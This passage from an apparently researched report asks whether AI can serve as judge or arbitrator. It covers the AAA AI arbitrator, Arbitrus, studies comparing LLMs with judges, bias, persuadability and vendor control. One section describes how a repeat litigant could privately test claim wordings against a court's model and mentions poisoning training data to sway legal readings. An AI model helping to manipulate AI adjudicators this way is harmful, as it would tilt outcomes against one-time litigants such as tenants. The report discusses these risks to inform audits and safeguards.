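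The AI then summarises each side's claims, exhibits and law, builds a timeline and sets out the main issues. The parties check this work and can correct it. In the deposit dispute, the tenant could point out that the summary had left out the leaking window. McCormack contrasts this process with her time as chief justice of Michigan, when she often saw appeals in which the lower court had ignored an issue.

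The parties do not see the next stages. The AI selects a human arbitrator from the AAA's list, and either party can have the arbitrator replaced by objecting on grounds such as bias. Feiner describes a series of screens on which the arbitrator approves or edits each key issue. The AI analyses the evidence and the law on each issue, the arbitrator comments, and the AI drafts an award, including any damages and costs, with brief reasons. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft, then signs the award. After that, the parties can ask only for corrections to clerical and arithmetical errors.

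The parties don't see the analysis or the draft, so their check can catch a misread document but not a bad evaluation. Judges don't usually show their drafts to the parties for further argument either, but they often reveal doubts by asking about them at a hearing, where the parties can respond.

This is the human sign-off rung on the ladder of automation. The rules call the AI's output a "preliminary decision", whereas *AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association's promotional page for the tool, says that the tool does not decide cases on its own. Both descriptions are accurate, since the award has no force until the arbitrator signs it. But the arbitrator starts from the AI's summaries instead of hundreds of pages of documents, and the award is due within five business days of the parties' deadline for feedback. In *AI Arbitration*, Gorer (2026) worries that arbitrators could become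 reviewers of the AI's output.

The restriction to documents keeps out only some of the cases that depend on witness testimony or credibility, although Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) says it excludes them. McCormack says the system accepts written witness statements, and two of these can contradict each other as flatly as the landlord and the tenant do. At launch, the AAA said the tool was not yet suitable for complex or subjective cases, so the deposit dispute may suit it less well than a construction dispute worth fifty times as much. The filing fee alone would also exceed the deposit.

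### Claimed savings and actual use

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) says its AI arbitrator resolves cases 20–25% faster and costs 35–45% less than ordinary documents-only arbitration. These figures are more forecasts than results. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, which the AAA published in October 2025, before the launch, already gave savings of 20–25% in time and at least 35% in cost, and attributed them to early testing. On its website, the AAA now calls much the same figures "early results".

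The system had few cases in its first months that could have produced such results. McCormack told The Verge in February 2026 that it had one case. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), it had not produced an award by March, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. Parties already in a dispute agree on little, and contracts signed before the launch could not have named the tool. The AAA has since opened it to commercial cases, but its page on the tool doesn't give the number of awards.

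Akin Gump reports that the AAA also expects cases that now take 60 to 75 days to take 30 to 45. That would be a cut of 40–50%, about twice the claimed saving, so the two forecasts are hard to reconcile. The AAA's timetable also allows for longer. If both sides used all their time, the response, the three rounds of submissions and the award would take nine weeks (45 business days), not counting the feedback stage. A case could finish in 30 to 45 days only if the parties filed early, or if the AAA starts counting later than the day of filing. Much of a simple arbitration is spent waiting for the parties, and faster drafting can't shorten that wait.

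### Arbitrus.ai

Arbitrus.ai is an arbitration service with no human arbitrator. Its developer, Fortuna Arbitration, planned to launch it in February 2025 at a tenth of the cost of ordinary arbitration, according to LawNext's *Legal Tech Startup to Launch AI-Powered Arbitration Service* (2025). No person would approve its awards, so they would be autonomous decisions.

In Law360's *Founders Of 'AI Judge' Arbitrus On Arbitration Tech's Promise*, the founders explain how Arbitrus finds the law. It first identifies the relevant jurisdiction, then ranks earlier cases by cosine similarity. This method turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects, and measures the angle between two lists. A score near 1 means that the texts cover similar subjects. It doesn't show whether the earlier case is still good law or which side it helps, so several AI models then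 check the sources against one another.

Gandall and colleagues tested the system on 100 hypothetical disputes and report no hallucinations, no incomplete responses and two ungrounded sources. These are good results for citations and coverage, but a judgment without these faults can still favour the wrong party. The researchers also argue that AI leaves no room for subjectivity unless someone raises its temperature, a setting that makes the output more random. The Kleros experiment is evidence against this, because its outcomes shifted when only the model version changed.

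It is unclear how much Arbitrus would charge. The paper says it would cut the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. But a footnote estimates that an efficient human arbitrator would charge $10,500 for a case worth less than $75,000, and that Arbitrus could charge half that. Even the lower price is several times the amount in dispute between the tenant and the landlord.

The legal argument for Arbitrus comes from the same paper. It relies on the Federal Arbitration Act, the 1925 law under which American courts enforce arbitration agreements, including the parties' chosen method of appointing an arbitrator. The argument is that parties who can choose anyone can choose a machine. Gandall is Fortuna's chief executive and McLaren its chief technology officer, and the paper's title tells readers to buy the product, so they have a commercial interest in this reading of the law. In Bloomberg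 Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University with no stated role in the company, calls it questionable whether courts could enforce an award that no human had signed.

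## Does AI apply the law as accurately as human judges?

When the facts are settled and the relevant law is in the file, the best LLMs have applied legal rules more consistently than federal judges given the same case. Older models did badly when they had to find the law themselves and write a full judgment. The main experiments leave out disputed facts, which decide many small claims.

Real judgments are a poor way to measure accuracy. An LLM may have seen a published case in training, most disputes end without a published opinion, and people often disagree about whether a judge got the law right. Experimenters avoid some of these problems by giving every participant the same invented case and changing one detail at a time.

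### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges and later on 91 law students. The experiment adapts a real appeal at the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A military leader had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding its crimes. The appeal depended on whether the law required him to have directed his help specifically at those crimes.

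The experiment had a 2 × 2 design, with four versions of the case that varied the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant was. Some participants received an earlier ruling that specific direction was unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction, and the others received a ruling that it was necessary, which favoured reversal. The defendant was either a man who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or one who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. A formalist, who decides by rules and precedent alone, would respond to the precedent and ignore the defendant's character.

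Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times through GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences and regression estimates in the paper.

| Precedent favours | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
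| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The largest gap between GPT-4o and the judges, 60 percentage points, is in the first row, where the defendant was sympathetic but precedent favoured upholding the conviction. Most judges reversed the conviction anyway, but GPT-4o never did. Across both defendants, GPT-4o upheld the conviction 33 points more often than the judges when precedent favoured that result. When precedent favoured reversal, it upheld the conviction 10 points less often, a difference that could be due to chance. Its results did not differ significantly from the students' in any version.

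Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o applies precedent correctly, but this is generous. It upheld the conviction in about three quarters of the runs in which the precedent favoured reversal. Overall its decision matched the precedent in 61 of 100 runs, and a program that upheld every conviction would have scored 50. The judges matched it about 42% of the time and the students roughly two thirds of the time, so the students did slightly better than the machine. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o leans towards upholding convictions because appeal courts usually do. (The precedents were persuasive and not binding, so a decision against them was not necessarily a mistake.)

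GPT-4o did better at writing reasons that fitted its decisions. Three of the 31 judges reversed the conviction but gave reasons for upholding it, which GPT-4o never did in 100 runs. GPT-4o also mentioned precedent in 99% of its short explanations, compared with 61% for judges and 63% for students. The judges had only an hour for a file that included a trial judgment of about 164,000 words. GPT-4o had no deadline, but the file exceeded its input limit, so it worked from its own summaries of the file.

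No judge mentioned sympathy, although it apparently influenced their decisions. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o respond to it too:

- They told it that real judges often consider how sympathetic a defendant is. Its explanations then mentioned the defendant's good works and dismissed them as irrelevant, and its decisions stopped following precedent as well.
- They asked it to predict how 25 judges would vote. It predicted 18 votes for upholding the conviction in three versions and 17 in the fourth.
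- They told it to adopt various judicial philosophies, including legal realism, which accepts that moral and practical considerations influence judges. It upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction every time.
- They asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. This did produce a sympathy effect, but according to the published text it ran the wrong way, with GPT-4o more likely to endorse the conviction of the sympathetic man.

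They also repeated the experiment with six other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and with other settings for GPT-4o. In 12 of the 14 repeats, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Both exceptions used GPT-4.1. A few repeats showed sympathy effects, though in one, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the effect was again reversed. Gemini 3 Pro, which could read the full documents, differed from both groups of humans much more than GPT-4o had. The size of these differences is consistent with a model that almost always followed the precedent.

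### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

Critics of the first study pointed out that a war crimes appeal is far from a judge's usual work. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, therefore used a car accident case from an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run on 61 federal judges. In the case, a passenger is severely injured while her friend is driving, and a court values her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. At the time of the original experiment, Kansas capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska had no cap. The judge only had to decide which state's law applied.

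Which state's law applied depended on where the court sat. Wyoming has a rule that the court applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which the court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to be the state where both people lived at the time of the accident. The accident always happened in one of the two states and the pair always lived in the other, so the two tests gave opposite answers. The experimenters also varied which person was more sympathetic, which made eight versions in all.

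Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 each version 25 times, and it gave the designated answer in all 200 runs. The judges did so 52% of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges.

| Court | Answer counted as correct | Judges | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Law of the state where the accident happened | 10 of 13 | 100 of 100 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Law of the state where both people lived | 22 of 48 | 100 of 100 |

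The judges scored 52% partly because almost four fifths of them worked under South Dakota's standard, where they did worse, whereas GPT-5's runs were split evenly. Giving all eight versions equal weight raises the judges' score to 61%.

It is also uncertain whether the South Dakota answers were wrong. Posner and Saran use the original definition of a correct answer in their calculations, but they doubt that the legal standard permits only one result. The standard requires the court to consider where the injury and the conduct occurred as well as where the people lived. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place there, a respectable argument under such a test. If the standard permits more than one result, some of the judges' apparent errors were lawful uses of discretion.

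At least some of the judges made legal mistakes. Of the 26 South Dakota opinions that departed from the designated answer, 14 treated the passenger and the driver as living in different states. The driver had moved away after the accident, but the test looks at where they lived when it happened. GPT-4o made the same mistake in an earlier version of Posner and Saran's study. Other judges may have wanted to avoid the cap. Judges applied it in only 31% of cases, although the designated answers required it in 46%. Both of the Wyoming judges who refused to apply it cited a public policy exception. GPT-5 was therefore probably more accurate than these judges, but by less than 48 percentage points.

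The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult, so Posner and Saran warn that those judges might do better in a real case. The warning matters less for lower courts, where judges often work under similar time pressure.

### One model, many runs

GPT-5 gave 200 correct answers, but Posner and Saran acknowledge that running one model many times is more like asking the same person repeatedly than asking 200 different judges. The runs show that GPT-5's answer to this problem is extremely stable. They can't establish its error rate on other problems, because they cover only eight versions of one case.

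Testing several models gives a better idea of how much the choice of model matters.

| Model | Designated answer chosen |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

GPT-4.1 scored 50% because in every run it applied the law of the state where the two people lived, which was always right under South Dakota's standard and always wrong under Wyoming's rule. The Wyoming judges departed from the rule three times in 13. If a court system had relied on GPT-4.1, every accident case under a rule like Wyoming's could have gone wrong in the same way, whereas different judges are likely to make different mistakes.

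Newer models have replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which date from 2025. The Kleros experiment with customer complaints used models from 2026, but it compared them with human jurors and had no designated correct answers, so it can't show whether the newer models apply the law more accurately.

Posner and Saran do not present the perfect score as a success for AI. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which Posner pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran go further and argue that GPT-4o's resemblance to students is evidence that it judged less well than the professionals. This inference is weak because a beginner and an expert can both get a question right. The resemblance was also not that close, since the students discussed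 policy in 63% of their explanations and GPT-4o never did. Still, an accuracy score measures good judging only if judges should always follow the rule, and Posner and Saran are unsure whether they should.

### An exam for Polish adjudicators

The American experiments gave the models a lot of help. Lawyers' memoranda set out each side's arguments, the file contained the relevant law, and the model had to choose between two answers and write a paragraph. In a small claim without lawyers, a judge may first have to work out which legal questions the case raises.

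*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, on the 2025 entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models had the same time limits as human candidates, and the real examining committee marked their answers. Unlike the human candidates, the models could search a database of legislation, commentary and past rulings.

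The first part was a multiple-choice test of 50 questions. GPT-4.1 got 74% right and Bielik 70%. Claude scored 40%, mainly because usage limits meant it answered only 30 questions, 20 of them correctly. The committee had expected more than 90% from anyone with access to the legislation.

In the second part, candidates had two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts. The pass mark was 50 out of 100. GPT-4.1 scored 37, Claude 30 and Bielik 8, and all three received zero for their use of legal provisions. They cited articles that did not exist and applied real ones to the wrong points. The committee found that GPT-4.1 had misidentified the legal issue and created a problem that was not in the case. Claude's decision was largely correct, but its reasons contradicted one another, which would have given the losing party good grounds to appeal.

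The same models were good at the formal checks that come before the merits. Karp and colleagues had them extract details from 101 past cases, such as the date of the appeal, the fee paid and the start of the time limit. GPT-4.1 was right about 98% of the time on average, and ordinary code then calculated the deadline. This supports the division of labour in the deposit dispute, where code handled the dates and sums. Such checks are also a large part of the work in uncontested cases.

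Karp and colleagues then had GPT-4o mark the written judgments, using the criteria and a correct legal analysis. It gave all three models between 85 and 90 points. It gave each model 28 out of 30 for legal provisions, where the committee had given no points. So a court could not safely have used GPT-4o to check another model's judgments. A better model might mark more accurately, but a court would need to test it against human markers first.

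The Polish exam measured the models against a pass mark, not against sitting judges, some of whom might also have struggled with it. The models were also weaker than later ones. GPT-4.1 got only half the answers right in the American accident case, even when given the law, so its failure on the Polish exam is not strong evidence about GPT-5 or its successors. The Polish result does show that a high score on legal knowledge does not guarantee a sound judgment.

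### Stable answers and persuasive ones

Some lawyers and judges have tested LLMs more informally. The American appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude entire case files and had it write judicial opinions. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked LLMs whether "landscaping" in an insurance policy covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline. *Generative Misinterpretation*, by Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, argues that such experiments do not show that LLMs are ready for judges to use.

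"Generative Misinterpretation" identifies two problems with using LLMs to decide legal questions. The first is a reliability gap, because a small change to the prompt, the model or its settings can reverse the answer. The second is an epistemic gap, because even a stable answer may not measure what it is supposed to. The paper compares this to a careful survey that asks breakfast-cereal buyers about the temperature of the sun. An LLM can produce a persuasive opinion without doing the legal reasoning that normally lies behind one, so the opinion's persuasiveness is not good evidence that it is right.

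The evidence on reliability is mixed. When Posner and Saran later repeated the war crimes experiment with GPT-4o and the same settings, 24 of the 100 outcomes changed. They also describe a 2025 study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, in which some models gave inconsistent answers to up to half of a set of hypothetical disputes, even with randomness set to zero. However, GPT-5 never changed its answer in the accident case, even when Posner and Saran rewrote its instructions to say it was part of an experiment. AI therefore seems to have become much more reliable on clear questions of law.

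It may remain wide where the evidence is thin, as the changed outcomes in the Kleros experiment suggest. A dispute over an unrecorded phone call resembles those customer complaints more than it resembles the choice between Kansas and Nebraska.

The epistemic objection is weaker against *Silicon Formalism* than against Unikowsky's experiments, because Klerman and Spamann fixed the correct answers in advance, so the results didn't depend on whether GPT-5's prose was persuasive. The Polish exam strongly supports the objection. Karp and colleagues report that the judgments at first seemed legally valid even to the examiners, who found the flaws only on closer reading. A tenant without a lawyer would be much less likely to find them.

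### Disputed facts

In the war crimes experiment, participants received a statement of agreed facts. In the accident case, they received the findings of an earlier judge who had supposedly stepped down. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 20 model configurations, likewise gives each model the facts along with the arguments. This is a sensible way to isolate legal reasoning, but it leaves out establishing the facts, which is often the hardest part of a lower-court judge's work. Taquidir's claim for unpaid fees, for example, depended on what two people had agreed orally, and neither of Posner and Saran's experiments tests whether an LLM could have decided that.

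The Polish exam offers a little evidence that LLMs handle facts poorly. For their analysis of the facts, GPT-4.1 received 5 points out of 30, Claude 8 and Bielik 4, although the exam paper had set the facts out for them. The committee found GPT-4.1's and Claude's statements of fact generally accurate, but Claude had largely copied its own from the paper. The models had more trouble explaining how the facts led to a result. If the testimony had conflicted, they would also have had to decide which facts to accept.

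*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that documents alone often can't show whether a witness is credible or whether the events described were physically possible. Assessing a witness involves considering demeanour and other non-verbal cues as well as consistency and possible bias, and a transcript leaves much of this out. The paper also argues that software that analyses a witness's speech, tone and facial expressions can assist lawyers but can't reliably detect lies.

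This is an argument rather than a test, and parts of it are stronger than others. An LLM can compare a witness's statement with earlier messages and invoices, and might do so more thoroughly than a judge with a full list of hearings. Not seeing a witness's demeanour puts an AI at a disadvantage only to the extent that demeanour helps judges recognise the truth. Questioning witnesses is probably more important, and a model that only reads the file can't do that.

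In one well-known case, a machine outperformed judges on a question of fact, although the question concerned the future and the machine was not an LLM. Posner and Saran discuss a 2018 study of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. A statistical model predicted that risk better than the judges did, and the researchers estimated that using it could cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. They could measure the model's accuracy by checking whether released defendants returned to court.

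In the deposit dispute, nobody would find out afterwards whether the tenant really made the call. If an AI and a judge disagreed about that, researchers couldn't tell from the court's records which was right. To compare them fairly, researchers would need disputes in which they already knew the truth, perhaps because they had staged the events. They would also have to give judges and models the same chance to question the people involved.

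## Can an AI judge be impartial and independent?

An LLM has no savings, friends or career to protect, so it avoids the most obvious form of partiality, a personal stake in the outcome. It is less reliable at treating similar parties alike, because its decision can change with the wording of a claim, the order of the arguments and sometimes a party's background. It may also not be independent of outside pressure, since the company that built it can usually alter or withdraw it.

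### Who has a stake in the outcome

An English judge who owns shares in one of the parties must normally leave the case to a colleague. An AI judge may have a similar conflict of interest if its developer is one of the parties. This could happen in the lower courts because large technology companies sell subscriptions and devices to millions of people, some of whom sue for refunds. A court could give such a claim to another company's model if it had one available. It could also test for favouritism by running the claim twice, once with the developer's name and once with a competitor's.

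The organisation that runs the system may have an interest too. An arbitration company may depend on the businesses that name it in their contracts, and replacing its human arbitrators with software wouldn't change that.

### How much a better argument is worth

A judge is supposed to respond to arguments, so it isn't always clear when responding to them becomes unfair. A judge whom nobody can persuade hasn't really heard the parties, but one who is too easy to persuade decides cases on the advocates' skill. Oisin Suttle and David Lillis examine this problem in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, first posted in April 2026 and later extended.

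Suttle and Lillis took 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four LLMs acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. Then 20 model set-ups, some of them the same model with more or less time to reason, were given the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, and asked who should win. The two arguments always came from different advocates. Each advocate appeared on either side at random, so over 24,000 trials it should have won about half its cases if the quality of argument made no difference.

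Every set-up favoured the better advocate. The table gives results for six of them, with win rates calculated from the study's scores.

| Model deciding | Better advocate's win rate, all pairings | Win rate in the most unequal pairing | Results that changed when the order was reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 73% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro for order) | 61% | 67% | 11% |
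| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 72% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, without reasoning | 69% | 90% | 16% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 70% | 82% | 26% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% |

A win rate of 73% would result if advocacy alone decided 46 of every 100 cases and the other 54 ended the same way whoever argued them. That is a large share, but these were deliberately hard cases. The merits also counted, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly favored one party in 13 of the 15 cases, whichever advocates appeared. A better argument should matter less in a small claim with an obvious answer.

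GPT-5 nano looks like the least persuadable model in the table, but it changed its answer in 58% of trials when the two sides swapped places. Random answers would have changed in about 50%. Suttle and Lillis conclude that some small models resist good arguments because they can't tell them from bad ones.

The most unequal pairing was usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, a model about 18 months older. So a landlord with a current AI subscription could have an advantage over a tenant with an outdated free chatbot, even if neither had a lawyer. The study can't show how much a human lawyer would add, because LLMs wrote all the arguments. Giving both advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case narrowed the gap in 14 of the 20 set-ups, but only slightly. A court that offered both parties the same list of legal points would therefore help the weaker side only a little.

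No human judges took the test, so nobody knows whether they would have done better. Some evidence suggests that the way a claim is drafted influences human judges too. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) describes an experiment in which lay people and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts. Retired judges generally rated the lay drafts lower, without knowing who had written each one. They rated the drafts' quality, though, and didn't decide the cases.

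Suttle and Lillis also tested what happens when only one side argues, which is closer to an undefended claim. Each model first decided a case from the facts, then read GPT-5.1's argument for the opposite result. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer in 7% to 11% of trials, while Qwen3-32B did so in 81% to 93%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% to 18%, but this rose to 55% to 66% when the prompt also contained its own earlier decision. A court that let the losing party comment on a provisional judgment would have to make sure that the model didn't change its decision just because that party objected.

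### Names, gender and dialect

Researchers usually test for bias by giving a model two copies of a case that differ in one irrelevant detail. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 11 LLMs this way on short scenarios from ten fields, including criminal sentencing and the merits of legal claims. Changing a name or another sign of race or gender altered 2.2% of decisions on average. Trivial edits, such as different punctuation, altered about 5%, so the effect of names was no greater than noise. Changing the prestige of a source altered 5.8% of decisions, and rephrasing facts more positively or negatively altered 5.0%.

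These figures are encouraging, especially for Claude Opus 4.6, which didn't change its decision in any of about 100 pairs that differed in name or race. But with a sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, which would be about 1,600 of the county court's 54,000 trials a year.

A test that counts only changed decisions can also miss smaller effects, such as a prison sentence that shifts by a few months while the verdict stays the same. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) asked 16 LLMs for prison sentences, using 177,100 versions of 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments with details altered. With the models' randomness set to zero, 14 of 15 showed more significant biases than chance would explain. Women generally received shorter sentences where gender mattered, and rural defendants tended to receive longer ones where household registration mattered. The defendant's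 wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models. In a small claim, the equivalent might be a slightly lower award for damaged furniture, which nobody would notice in a single case.

Most of these models were small or medium-sized and did little explicit reasoning, so the results are weaker evidence about the best current ones. Their predicted sentences were also off by more than five years on average. However, Hu and colleagues found no sign that newer models were fairer, and models that predicted real sentences more accurately tended to be more biased. That makes sense if real sentences are biased, because a model that imitates them closely will copy the bias.

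Earlier studies found similar patterns in people: jurors treated women more leniently in a child sexual abuse case, and Chinese courts punished rural defendants more harshly. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes research showing that results in China also depend on the province where a court hears the case. In an experiment cited by *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), irrelevant numbers influenced the sentences legal experts proposed, and American federal judges apparently responded to a defendant's character when the law made it irrelevant. An AI judge with some bias could therefore still be fairer than the human judge it replaced. To find out, researchers would have to give AI and human judges the same pairs of cases, which these studies of LLMs didn't do.

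Bias against a dialect may be a greater problem in court because a judge has to compare two people's accounts. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three LLMs on 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English. The models rated each tweet for traits such as intelligence, politeness and coherence. They rated the African American English versions worse, and the gap generally grew when both versions were presented together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect of dialect was 52% larger in side-by-side comparisons. The other two models were small, and rating a tweet for politeness is different from deciding a case, but whether an AI judge believes a tenant could depend on similar impressions.

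One possible safeguard is to have an LLM extract the relevant facts and ordinary code apply fixed rules to them. Basu and Chakraborty found that this reduced the number of changed decisions for seven of nine models. It made GPT-5.2 worse, probably because the model extracted facts inconsistently. Fixed rules also can't decide whose account to believe when people disagree about a phone call.

### The order of the arguments

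Some of the results that changed when Suttle and Lillis reversed the parties probably changed by chance. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer in 92% of runs, so two runs would disagree by chance between 8% and 15% of the time. Its 11% rate of changed results may therefore be entirely due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer in 97% of runs, so two runs would disagree by chance at most 6% of the time, and its 18% rate is harder to explain that way.

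The order in which options are presented still affects newer models' judgments. In *Tampered ML* (2026), LLMs compared original machine learning research with versions containing a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 often chose correctly when the two versions were shown in one order but not the other. In 92% of those cases, its reasons for the correct choice showed that it had found the flaw. The order apparently affected whether the model noticed or gave weight to a flaw it could find.

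According to the National Law Review, human inconsistency follows patterns, while AI inconsistency looks like random noise. The evidence on gender and order suggests that LLMs have both kinds. Even purely random inconsistency would be unfair to a tenant who lost a claim that would have succeeded on another run.

### Who controls the model

Briggs contrasts judges, who swear an oath, with the mainly American companies that own the leading AI platforms. The contrast is partly about independence, because the companies exist to make money and owe no loyalty to the United Kingdom. Briggs suspects that rules of court procedure may not be the main way to control them, and that other forms of regulation may have to start from nothing.

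Briggs gives no example of a company interfering in a case. But a company could affect a £900 deposit dispute without taking any interest in the case, because the company decides how to train the model and when to change it. Its home government or a large customer could also put pressure on the company, and the parties would probably never know. A state-owned model would end the reliance on a foreign company but create a different conflict of interest, since public bodies are often parties themselves. For example, a council seeking to evict a tenant shouldn't have its case decided by a model that the government can adjust.

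A court could instead download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained model for others to run. The developer couldn't then change or withdraw the court's copy, but the copy would still reflect the developer's training choices. Large open models also did worse than large closed ones in Suttle and Lillis's trials. The better advocate won 64% to 70% of the time when large open models were judging, compared with 60% to 63% when large closed models were. Those models date from 2025, so a court would need to repeat the comparison with current models.

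Whoever chooses the model also has some influence over who wins. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had 20 LLMs play 12 kinds of juror in 500 criminal cases written to be contestable. The answers were unanimous in only three cases, though the juror profiles and the defendants' statements caused some of the disagreement. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), by contrast, different models agreed with one another much more than people did. The choice of model probably matters most in cases that could reasonably go either way. Brazil tries to keep that choice with the courts. Its rules strongly favor tools that the courts provide, and a judge who uses a private subscription is personally responsible for the result.

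Developers also replace their models often. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before Suttle and Lillis had finished their tests, so they switched to version 3.1 and reran the original prompts. A court can't reopen its old cases every time this happens. In the Kleros experiment, the next version of Claude ruled for the company more often. After a similar update, a tenant could lose a claim that her neighbour had won a week earlier with the same lease and evidence.

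When a higher court changes the law, it publishes a judgment that explains the change. A developer's unannounced update to an AI model can have a similar effect on results, and the court may not notice. Developers also control some settings. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, notes that OpenAI set the randomness of its o1 model at a fixed level, so a court using it couldn't have turned the randomness down.

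### How a repeat player could learn what wins

A lender with 10,000 contested claims a year, each for £500, could use one wording in half of them and another in the rest, keep whichever won more often, and then test a new variation. About 1,500 decisions on each wording would usually be enough to detect a rise in its win rate from 60% to 65%. Across all its claims, that rise would be worth £250,000 a year. The borrowers could learn nothing comparable from their own cases, because most of them would be in court only once.

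If the court used a commercial model, the lender wouldn't need to file the test claims. It could run thousands of drafts through the same model in private and send the court the most successful version.

Such a lender would probably find something useful. Suttle and Lillis found that Gemini 3 Pro tended to favour the advocate who made fewer points, while the Qwen models favoured the one who made more. They warn that strong cases may allow different arguments from weak ones, so some of these patterns might not help a party who copied them. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the content the same, though it used general questions rather than legal cases. When only one of two equivalent answers displayed citations, GPT-5.5 picked that answer 86% of the time, while Claude and DeepSeek picked it about half the time. Instructions to disregard citations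 eliminated a related preference for answers with worse citations, but a court can only give such an instruction once it knows about the weakness.

A judge quoted in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) raised the possibility that future litigants might corrupt the text that developers train models on, to get a reading of the law they prefer. This would be slower than testing drafts and much harder to aim at a particular case.

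Companies already study human judges, but each judge decides relatively few of a company's cases, and wording that works on one may fail with another. If every court used the same model, a successful trick would work in all of them until somebody discovered it.

### What audits and frozen models can fix

Supporters of AI judges can fairly reply that a model doesn't seek promotion or get tired. *Generative Gap Filling* cites a 2011 study in which the share of favourable parole rulings fell during a session and recovered after the judges' meal breaks, though critics have questioned whether the breaks caused this. Software removes that kind of variation and the judge's personal interests, but not the interests of the company or court that runs it.

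Courts can also audit a model far more thoroughly than they can audit a human judge. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean test of LLMs for judicial work, changes only protected details in a decision, such as gender, nationality or regional origin, and checks whether the model's answers change. A human judge would soon recognise the repeated case, but a model can be run on thousands of pairs with no memory of earlier ones. Auditors don't need to know the right answer to do this. They can check whether the model accepts the tenant's account equally often under a different name without knowing whether she phoned her landlord about the window.

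An audit finds only the biases it tests for, and finding a bias doesn't remove it. Kondapally and colleagues retrained a model to rate both dialects equally, but some gaps shrank and others grew, especially when the model compared two tweets directly. Bias from the order of the arguments is easier to deal with. A court could run every case in both orders and send it to a human judge if the results differed. With a model like Claude Sonnet 4.5, that might happen in nearly a fifth of hard cases.

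Freezing the model would prevent silent updates. The court would keep one version, announce any replacement in advance and audit the new version before using it. This requires either an open-weight model or a contract that stops the developer from withdrawing the version in use. A frozen model can still answer the same question differently on different runs, and it keeps its known faults until the court replaces it.

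Publishing the frozen model would let tenants' groups and researchers audit it, but it would also let every lender practise on an exact copy. Keeping it secret would make practice harder, though lenders could still learn from their own results, and the public would have to trust the court's audits. A court could make a trick that works on one model less useful by assigning cases at random among several frozen models. Two tenants with identical claims might then get different results because their cases went to different models, as might happen now with different judges.

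## Can an AI give reasons that satisfy the duty to explain a decision?

An LLM can write fuller reasons than most small claims judges have time to give, at almost no cost. But those reasons can be wrong, and even good ones may have had little to do with the result. People disagree about how much that matters, partly because the reasons human judges give may also have had little to do with their decisions.

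### What reasons are for

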